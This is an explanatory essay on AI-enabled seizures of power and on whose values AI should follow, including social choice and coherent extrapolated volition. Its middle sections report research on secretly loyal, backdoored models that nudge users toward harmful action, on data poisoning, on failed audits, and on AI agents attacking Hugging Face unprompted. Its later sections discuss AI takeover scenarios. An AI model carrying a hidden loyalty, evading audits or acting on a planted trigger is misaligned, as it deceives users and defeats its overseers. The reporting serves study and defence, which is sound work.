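The harm could be permanent. Once in power, a ruler could replace even the people who had helped him and use AI to pursue his goals far into the future. If his country led the world in AI, he might also gain control of other countries.

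### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought's researchers recommend that AI developers train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help plant secret loyalties in an AI. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could give each officer a small group of robots, or require several people to approve orders to a large group. It should also buy weapons from several suppliers that do not all use the same company's AI to design them. Each weapon could have an off-switch that does not depend on how its neural network behaves.

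Other measures would make these rules harder to evade. Auditors would examine a model's internal workings, training data and training code. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others could detect later tampering. A test team would try to plant a secret loyalty in a model under realistic conditions to see whether anyone noticed.

One objection is that the person planning a coup may be the person in charge of the safeguards. The researchers reply that some safeguards would be hard for one leader to remove. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and legislators would resist losing their access to information. The researchers also think many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect barriers could prevent most attempts.

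They add that nobody knows who will eventually be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to agree on limits now. This argument seems weaker for the few people who already run a leading AI company or a powerful country, since they are more likely than most to benefit.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that the US government lead the defence against hidden tampering with AI. Intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security, the national standards institute would write guidance, and companies and security agencies would share information about threats. This plan makes sense against foreign spies and rogue employees, but it offers less protection against a president, who directs some of the agencies that would carry out the checks.

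### Whether secret loyalty is an alignment problem

In the narrow sense of alignment, an AI is aligned if it does what its user wants, so whether it is aligned depends on who counts as the user. Reeves's robots are perfectly aligned with Reeves, but from the army's point of view they are deceptively misaligned, because they behave well during testing and pursue a different goal later.

Filan argued in the AXRP interview that secret loyalty is basically the same as deceptive misalignment, and he found some hope in this. A company that created a secretly loyal AI would have to wonder whether the AI was loyal to the company or only pretending. Company leaders already have comfortable lives, and even if they were 95 per cent sure of the AI's loyalty, they would be taking a one-in-20 risk of helping an AI take over the world.

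Davidson was not convinced, because an AI's ability to hide a goal does not show that it has a hidden goal of its own, and the company might have much better tests than outside auditors do. The company could train the AI to pass the auditors' tests, then check it with tests the AI had never seen. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems start scheming for themselves, because a scheming AI has to work out alone how to pass every test, while a plotter could set a million AI researchers to work on the problem.

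Filan then pointed out that a coup would require spreading the AI faster and further than the company otherwise would. Davidson agreed that this would make a company worried about misalignment hesitate. But he expects companies to worry too little and spread their AI everywhere anyway, so a plotter might not have to take much extra risk.

An attacker also has an alignment problem to solve, as Dave Banerjee discusses in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). Someone who tried to make a model subtly favour North Korea's leader might end up with one that noticeably supported dictators in general. Ordinary training after the tampering might also erase the loyalty, and to prevent this, the attacker would have to make the model incorrigible. Banerjee sees little evidence so far that unintended side effects would stop an attacker.

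Even so, Banerjee argues that secret loyalty is easier to defend against than misalignment. Somebody has to ask for it, probably by instructing an AI researcher in plain language, and a company can monitor those instructions. Catching the attacker removes that threat, whereas misalignment may come back in the next training run. An attacker is also unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so models from different companies could check each other's work. Only a limited number of people could plausibly benefit. He counts about 25 who deserve the most attention, or between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included.

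*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, also treats the existence of a specific beneficiary as an advantage for defenders. This advantage is real against a spy or a dishonest engineer, but it would help little against someone like Reeves, because he would control the records of his own instructions and no equally capable company would exist to check his models. Banerjee himself thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others.

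### Attempts to detect a secret loyalty

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites the case as an example of how a deployed model can favour one person without telling its users, whether or not anyone planned it.

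In the first deliberate test, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) built models of three sizes with a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models behaved like ordinary assistants until a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on. They then encouraged the user to take harmful action. They did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring out the loyalty, but in no more than 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

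The researchers then acted as auditors who could talk to the models but not look inside them. They tried five methods, including direct questions and prompts that began the model's answer for it, and collected 30 responses for each. No method worked when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew what circumstances would activate it. When the auditor knew the politician's name instead, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of responses, and most other methods did worse.

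These results make Banerjee's short list of suspects more interesting. Suppose an auditor has 25 names, one of which is correct, and each question about the correct person has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the loyalty. Asking 20 questions about each name would take 500 questions and find the loyalty 88 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88. In some harder versions of the experiment, direct questions worked only 3 per cent of the time, which would reduce the auditor's chance to 46 per cent. In the hardest version, they never worked. The real chances could also be lower because if one question fails to expose the loyalty, similar questions may fail too.

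An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating circumstances brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its attempts on the three models. But the smallest model also seemed loyal in 70 per cent of attempts before the researchers had made it loyal. A leading enough conversation may therefore make a model appear loyal when it isn't.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of the data, and it picked out harmful conversations even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share fell. But outside auditors often lack access to the training data. Kwon and colleagues warn that a model can pick up traits from data that looks harmless, so reading the data will not always be enough.

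Auditors who can examine or modify a model have more methods available, but researchers are still learning how far to trust those methods. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with various planted behaviours and an AI investigator that could use different tools to find them. Some tools that performed well on their own did not help the investigator. The most helpful tools used other AI models to write varied test prompts. Success also depended heavily on how a model was trained, and some training methods made models much harder to audit.

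*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found similar differences for techniques that examine a model's internal activity, even among models that displayed the planted behaviour equally often. This makes auditing harder, because an attacker can choose the training method that best hides a loyalty.

A method from November 2026, a restricted form of further training, had more success. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models and tested the method on the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour when triggered. It worked on all seven. The screening made the test cleaner but excluded models that showed their behaviour less reliably, and an attacker might want a loyalty that rarely shows.

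Most of these experiments used fairly small models with narrow planted behaviours, whereas Reeves's systems would have to judge for themselves when and how to help him. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models were not yet aware or independent enough to scheme on someone's behalf like this, but expected that to change soon. Their view that models could not yet do this is less reassuring given that the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves and took risks for their peers.

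### Destruction by many people

Keeping AI loyal to its user does not protect people if the user wants to kill them. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it provides, whether humans or machines use it. He thinks people who worry mainly about AI escaping control have confused controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it.

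Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a deadly virus and help release it. He argues that even if developers train their AI to refuse, armies, some open-source groups and people who dislike censorship will want AI without such limits, and the techniques that make a model safe can also help make an unsafe one. He adds that "understand reality" is a clear goal for developers, but people will never fully agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

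Nielsen uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to answer another objection, that hardly anyone wants to end the world. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, and one historian writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million. Groups like this have usually failed through incompetence, and a helpful superintelligence would give them the skills they lacked.

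Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society will adapt. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and defenders will have superintelligent help too. He accepts that people have handled thousands of earlier technologies by fixing problems as they arose, but he fears that AI will produce dangerous inventions faster than institutions can respond, and that some will be much easier to use than to defend against.

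This risk depends on whether there are cheap technologies that could kill most of humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea that they exist the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nobody is known to have found one. One candidate is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists who had worked towards making them publicly gave up the research and warned others about it. The example supports Nielsen's fear that curiosity can lead to such discoveries, but it also shows that scientists can notice a danger in time.

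If such an invention became widely available, the total risk could be large even if each person was very unlikely to use it. Suppose 1,000 actors can each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent a year. Reducing the yearly risk to 1 per cent would require cutting the number of actors to ten or making each a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

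### Whether alignment work can hasten the danger

Nielsen's most controversial claim is that alignment research brings this situation closer. His main example is training AI on human feedback, a method Christiano helped develop. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped it become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. That success drew enormous sums of money into the race to build more powerful AI.

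Nielsen calls this kind of alignment work "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it when it improves their products. They have less reason to pay for stronger public institutions or for defences against engineered diseases. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

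As Nielsen argues, if recipes for ruin exist and many people can get unrestricted AI, having each AI obey its user will not prevent a disaster. His claim that alignment research makes things worse overall is much less certain. It depends on how much the research speeds up AI and on how dangerous less controllable products would have been. Reliable AI could also help people build the defences he wants.

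He advises asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. He favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but says he does not see a complete path to success.

### Evidence on misuse

Nielsen's evidence on biological weapons comes from the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Esvelt found that fine-tuning an existing open model cost only a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Anyone can do this once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Esvelt concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

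This shows that safeguards on an open model can be cheap to remove, but not that the model's advice would have been enough to make a weapon, which also requires materials and practical skill. Nielsen thinks it was once reasonable to say that AI added little to an internet search, but that this argument gets weaker as models improve.

A small group can also tamper with other people's AI. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public collections of code, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on it. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with model size, even though larger models train on much more text. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models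 in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of bad data more quickly than smaller ones.

They are particularly worried about AI that writes software. In their imagined attack, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers corrupt a popular coding assistant so that it adds subtle flaws to American programs. By the time anyone notices, nine months later, banks, government agencies and weapons makers have all used the assistant, and nobody can tell which code is safe.

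The attack on Hugging Face is a different kind of evidence about computer security, because AI agents carried it out without being told to attack anyone. But someone who wanted to attack a company could presumably use similar agents to do it. None of these cases shows how likely each person with access is to cause a catastrophe, which is the number that matters most in the calculation above, and the 0.1 per cent used there is only an illustration.

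### When one remedy defeats another

The simplest defence against misuse is to let fewer people use dangerous AI, but that is also how somebody gains the exclusive access that makes a coup possible. To compare the two risks, suppose that each organisation with access still has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of a coup is 10 per cent a year when only one organisation has the AI, and falls in proportion as more organisations are able to stop each other.

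| Organisations with access | Catastrophic misuse in a year | Coup in a year | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 63% |

With these invented numbers, ten organisations are much safer than one or 1,000. Someone who applied Yudkowsky's bar for success would ignore the chance of a coup, because people living under a dictator are still alive. They would therefore prefer a single organisation.

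Forethought's researchers also recommend a middle course, but how widely they would share access depends on what the AI can do. They would make AI help with political and strategic planning widely available, because it is mostly useful and is dangerous mainly when only one side has it. They would give hacking abilities first to the people who protect important computer systems. They would limit access to military abilities and have several government bodies oversee how they are developed and used.

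They admit that merging all advanced AI development into one project could slow the race between companies, leave more time for safety work and make theft by foreign governments harder. But it would also leave nobody outside the project able to check it for secret loyalties. Blocking a dangerous use for everyone is safe only if the block cannot fail, because the one person who got around it would have exclusive access.

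Nielsen starts from the opposite danger and reaches the same conflict. He writes that other groups will build their own superintelligence, with different aims, unless one organisation rises to "totalitarian dominance". A society could therefore avoid his danger by accepting the one that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Loyal AI does not remove this choice. Neither danger has an obvious remedy that doesn't worsen the other, so together they meet the standard for a hard problem.

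### The pessimists' answer

Yudkowsky does consider the spread of dangerous AI in item 4 of the list on MIRI's website. He argues that weaker and weaker actors will become able to destroy the world, because computer chips are everywhere and better algorithms keep being published. If all the powerful actors agree to hold back, he says, they only gain time unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

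This resembles Nielsen's argument, but Yudkowsky's actors destroy the world because they cannot control what they have built, whatever they wanted it to do, while Nielsen's may have perfect control. Yudkowsky thinks that even one careless developer is probably fatal, and that it makes little difference whether that developer is a democrat or a tyrant. This is why he complains, in the bridge comparison he added in 2025, that people talk about who should hold the "pot o' gold" and not about the strength of the steel.

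Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, combines the two concerns. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AI systems will not need humans, and that one to ten artificial minds might end up deciding almost everything. But he says that nobody currently gets to choose those minds' values, because alignment remains unsolved.

Davidson and his co-authors accept part of this. They say that somebody could stage a coup with AI that, without their knowing it, was only pretending to be loyal, and might then lose power to it. If alignment is as difficult as Yudkowsky thinks, such a coup would soon lead to an AI takeover.

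The answer is less convincing if alignment succeeds, because Yudkowsky's own plan in 2022 would have concentrated power. Christiano argues in his sixth disagreement that a laboratory able to carry out a pivotal act could also dictate a new world order. It would supposedly use its overwhelming force only for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers, but governments would be right to see the laboratory as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. He also thinks ordinary political persuasion is more promising, even though it would have to be unusually successful.

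Andrew Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that a laboratory would need employees willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders to carry out a pivotal act. Its chief executive would then have good reason to fear that one of them might steal the AI and use it against him for some greater good.

Yudkowsky's essay *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* lists "trustworthy command" as one requirement for a responsible project. At minimum, the people in power must not oppose the idea of aligning AGI or want to put an AGI in every household. The essay also calls for a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors. That lead would give a careful project time to work on safety, but it would also give its commander the exclusive access that worries Davidson.

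Defenders of pivotal acts can reply that a competent worldwide partnership would be better but does not exist, so whoever builds the AI first will make the decision. That is a reason to accept the danger of a seizure of power, whereas Christiano's objection concerns the size of that danger.

MIRI now argues that extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. A successful halt would prevent the worst forms of both misuse and seizure of power, since neither a doomsday cult nor a president would have a superintelligence to command. The reasoning of item 4 implies that the halt would have to cover chips and algorithms everywhere, and governments would need broad powers of inspection to enforce it. Many countries could share those powers and watch each other's use of them, whereas a laboratory that had just carried out a pivotal act would have no equal to restrain it.

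## Whose values an AI should follow when people disagree

Even if nobody uses AI to seize power, and the people in charge of a powerful system want it to serve everyone, they still have to decide what it should do when people want different things. People disagree about abortion, immigration and the treatment of animals, and more information does not always resolve these disagreements.

### Installing a goal and choosing one

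Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, divides alignment into two questions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020): the technical question of how to make an AI reliably act on a goal, and the normative question of which goal to give it. These correspond roughly to aimability and goalcraft. Gabriel examines the view, which he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical question first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Some people who believe this conclude that the normative question can wait.

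Gabriel doubts the thesis because the way engineers build an AI may limit the values they can give it. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. This closely resembles utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness. It fits less well with rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. A designer could subtract 1,000 points whenever the AI kills an innocent person, but the AI would then kill someone if doing so gained it 1,001 points. Engineers can impose strict limits instead, but Gabriel notes that they must specify these fully in advance, and that the trained system tends to respect them only approximately.

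Letting an AI learn values from people still requires a normative judgement, because somebody has to choose which people it learns from and whether to leave out the behaviour of sociopaths or fanatics. People's choices also show only what they do, which may be wrong.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that most technical discussion imagines one person with one AI agent. Even then, designers have to decide whether the agent should follow the user's instructions, intentions or interests, and when there are many users, they also have to decide whose it should follow.

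Gabriel looks for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than trying to discover the true morality and build it into an AI. He draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who had found the true morality could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason, so an AI built on it would impose one group's values on the rest. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles.

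One approach is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights, which they may support for different religious or philosophical reasons. Nearly everyone agrees that people deserve protection from violence, but this principle gives an AI little guidance when violence isn't at issue. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it means. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed widely on what the principles meant. People in Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing the guidelines.

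Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they were or what they believed. Gabriel thinks people in that position would probably want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. The remaining approach is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

### Three kinds of pluralism

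Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a language model could do this. An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerable model adopts whatever viewpoint someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

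Suppose users ask whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. In their country, 55 per cent of people say yes, 35 per cent say no, and 10 per cent say only in exceptional cases.

| Kind of pluralism | What the AI does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three positions in one answer | Somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable, and a weak one may look as well supported as the others |
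| Steerable | Answers as a Catholic or a secular liberal would, if asked to | Somebody has to decide which viewpoints to allow, and the AI may stereotype the people who hold them |
| Distributional | Says yes in about 55 of 100 conversations, no in 35 and "only in exceptional cases" in 10 | Somebody has to choose the population, and the AI will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them |

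Sorensen and colleagues do not think every system needs all three kinds of pluralism, and they say one model may be unable to provide them all. An Overton model would give every user the same broad answer, while a distributional model would give most users a single opinion.

All three are easier to apply when an AI only has to talk. Suppose instead that an AI runs the country's health service and must decide whether to offer assisted dying. An Overton model can describe the options without choosing one. A steerable model will do what the person steering it wants, which leaves open who should steer it. A distributional model would approve about 55 per cent of requests at random, which hardly anyone would consider fair. Making a shared decision requires a way to combine people's views.

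Current training may also make models less representative. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of people in several countries, before and after alignment training. They measured the distance between sets of answers, where zero is an exact match. After training, the distance between Google's Gemma model and people in Japan rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and its distance from people in the United States rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Japanese and American people's answers were only 0.26 apart, so the trained model was about twice as far from each country as the countries were from each other.

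Nearly all the other comparisons also showed an increase. This is probably because a model's first stage of training rewards it for predicting text, so it learns to give answers in roughly the proportions in which people wrote them. Alignment training does not teach the model to match those proportions, and it tends to concentrate the model's answers on a few options. A model that always gives the same answer cannot match a divided population. The models tested were small or early, and the researchers called for much larger tests.

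### Voting in circles

Combining preferences can fail even with three people. Suppose they are choosing how a chatbot should respond to a question about assisted dying. It could give its opinion (A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C).

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whatever the chatbot does, two of the three people would rather it did something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, B against C leads to A, and C against A leads to B. A developer who sets the order can therefore get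 any of the three results while following the majority at every step.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain what his theorem means for AI. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

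- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- The group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, the group prefers A to B whenever one particular person does, whatever everyone else thinks.

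The usual way out is to relax the last condition, which allows many different voting rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules disagree:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method uses the head-to-head results. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which forms a cycle. The method drops the closest result, A's win over B, so B comes first.

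All three rules are reasonable, but each produces a different winner. Under the Borda count, which relaxes Arrow's last condition, C beats B when A is on the ballot, but B beats C by 13 to 10 if A drops out.

Borda can also reward dishonesty. Nine voters rank B first and C second. If two of them falsely rank C last, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24.

### How training on human feedback settles disagreements

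Developers who train an AI on human feedback also use a voting rule, though they may not think of it as one. People choose between two answers at a time, and the developers use those choices to train a preference model, also called a reward model, to score new answers. In the usual method, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the model predicts that people will choose it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent.

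*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with enough data this method ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means how often an answer wins on average against the others. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual win rate. A higher-scoring answer has a higher predicted chance against any given rival, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores. The proof assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, which real models can do only approximately.

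*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may be a good way to compromise, but critics say it rewards blandness. Many developers first replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This turns Borda into a different rule, Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. In the three-voter cycle each answer wins one, so all three tie under Copeland.

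Borda is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models often produce. In the example with 23 voters, C wins 54 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins 52 per cent. If the AI writes two almost identical versions of C and voters split evenly between them, B's average rises to 54 per cent, because it now beats two versions of C instead of one, and the average for each version of C falls to 53 per cent. B then has the highest score, although no voter has changed their mind.

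### Strong and weak preferences

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that uses customer feedback to train an assistant for college applicants. Most of the customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority may be unable to afford college without the grant.

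Let A be an answer that leaves out the grant and B an answer that includes it. Suppose 60 per cent of raters get a benefit of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other 40 per cent get 0 from A and 10 from B.

| | Share of raters who prefer it | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A (leaves out the grant) | 60% | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| B (includes the grant) | 40% | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Option A wins under both majority vote and Borda count, although B does more than six times as much good on average. The reward model has no data on which raters are poor. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgements but that the model does not receive.

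More comparisons would not help. If the minority got a benefit of only 1 from B, they would still choose B every time, so the data would be the same. But B's average benefit would then be 0.4, and A would be the better answer. B is better only if the minority's benefit is above 1.5, and the comparisons cannot show whether it is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result.

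Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in the majority claimed a benefit of 10 instead of 1, A's average would appear to be 6 and A would win again. The researchers also warn that giving in to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The veil of ignorance does not automatically settle the matter either. A rule that favours the worst-off person cannot choose between A and B, because somebody gets nothing under either.

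Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and half by how harmless. The reward models were trained without information about which standard the raters had used.

An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to get past an AI's safeguards. Using the new method and judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The method can find hidden disagreement, but developers still have to decide what to do about it. Judging answers by the low end, for example, gives people who object to an answer something close to a veto.

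### What people said when researchers asked them

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described their values and how they thought AI should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations, many about controversial subjects, with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. PRISM links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, whereas earlier datasets often recorded only which of two answers an anonymous worker preferred.

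People differ about how much an AI's values matter, as well as about which values it should have. Most participants agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values. The average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, which means that roughly a third of people gave scores below 28 or above 80.

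The wishes participants stated in the survey also matched only weakly with the reasons they gave for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues say the task design may partly explain this. If the mismatch is real, developers who follow people's stated principles will build different systems from developers who follow the same people's ratings. The sample was far from representative of the world's population, because everyone in it spoke English and it leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

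Another approach is to ask the public for principles. Anthropic developed constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge answers during training. Anthropic's researchers admitted choosing their first list in a "fairly ad-hoc way". Conitzer and colleagues call for a more principled approach and cite a 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, as an example.

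In that experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. About half the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's list did about as well on tests of ability as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less social bias. The experiment showed that people can agree on a useful list of rules. But the organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, so it did not show how to settle disagreements.

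Later work has made pluralistic models easier to build. An earlier system combined a general model with several others that represented particular communities, and needed another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present a range of views by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods for steering models towards particular users or groups, some of which need very little information about the user or group. These methods help when each person can have a different answer, which isn't possible for shared decisions such as a country's law on assisted dying.

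It can also be hard to tell whose values a model is applying. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well language models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one area of work, some models followed the policy much more closely than others but reached the right decision about equally often. For example, one model might follow a bank's lending rules while another approves applicants who resemble typical successful ones, and their decisions would differ only for unusual applicants.

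### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed an answer to the problem of disagreement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), long before most of this research. The paper begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition", or what he would want if he knew the facts, is to take box B.

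Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. An AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes people share. It would first work out what humanity wanted to replace it with, which could be a constitution, another AI or nothing. Yudkowsky hoped this would let people correct the programmers' mistakes.

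Yudkowsky explains the choice by imagining that members of al-Qaeda are about to build a superintelligence and honestly want to avoid ruining the future. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its values. The best advice each could give the other is to consult all of humanity and to allow for being wrong. This works much like the veil of ignorance, because Yudkowsky asks people to recommend a rule without naming themselves in it.

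### What CEV does when wishes conflict

Yudkowsky expected many conflicts to disappear as the AI worked out what people would want, because some come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning and others from impulses that people wish they did not have. He also argued that the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

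For the conflicts that remain, he proposed weighing how strongly people feel and how settled their views are. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. In the Pell Grant example, this would allow the minority to win. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and wrote that it should be slow to say "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no'".

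Two days after writing these rules, he decided they should probably not be part of the original design. If the AI always had to compromise, he reasoned, people could never agree to remove that requirement. He left both versions in the essay and said he was still working on the problem.

The AI should leave people's options open where the future depends on decisions they have not yet made. If their wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut itself down safely. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and says the AI must not invent an agreement. The programmers could try a few other reasonable ways of asking what humanity wants, but they would have to give up on CEV if those failed too.

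Yudkowsky also considers that most people might agree on something terrible. If 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after this reflection, they might vote to let anyone create conscious beings in a computer and torture them, or to exclude the kinder 20 per cent from future decisions. He calls this "a real possibility", but he refuses to prevent it by writing a list of rights into the AI. He argues that programmers who did so would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

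Yudkowsky's safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who might look at the result before the AI acts and could veto it but not change it. This protects people only if the judge recognises the danger. The judge might also veto something good, because he notes that people from 1800 would have been horrified by much of modern life.

### Whether CEV assumes that people will agree

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the main problems with the proposal (CEV) that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky does not strictly assume that they will, since he says what should happen if they don't. But CEV can guide an AI only where people would agree after reflection. Where they would still disagree, it leaves the matter open or shuts down, and people have to settle their differences some other way.

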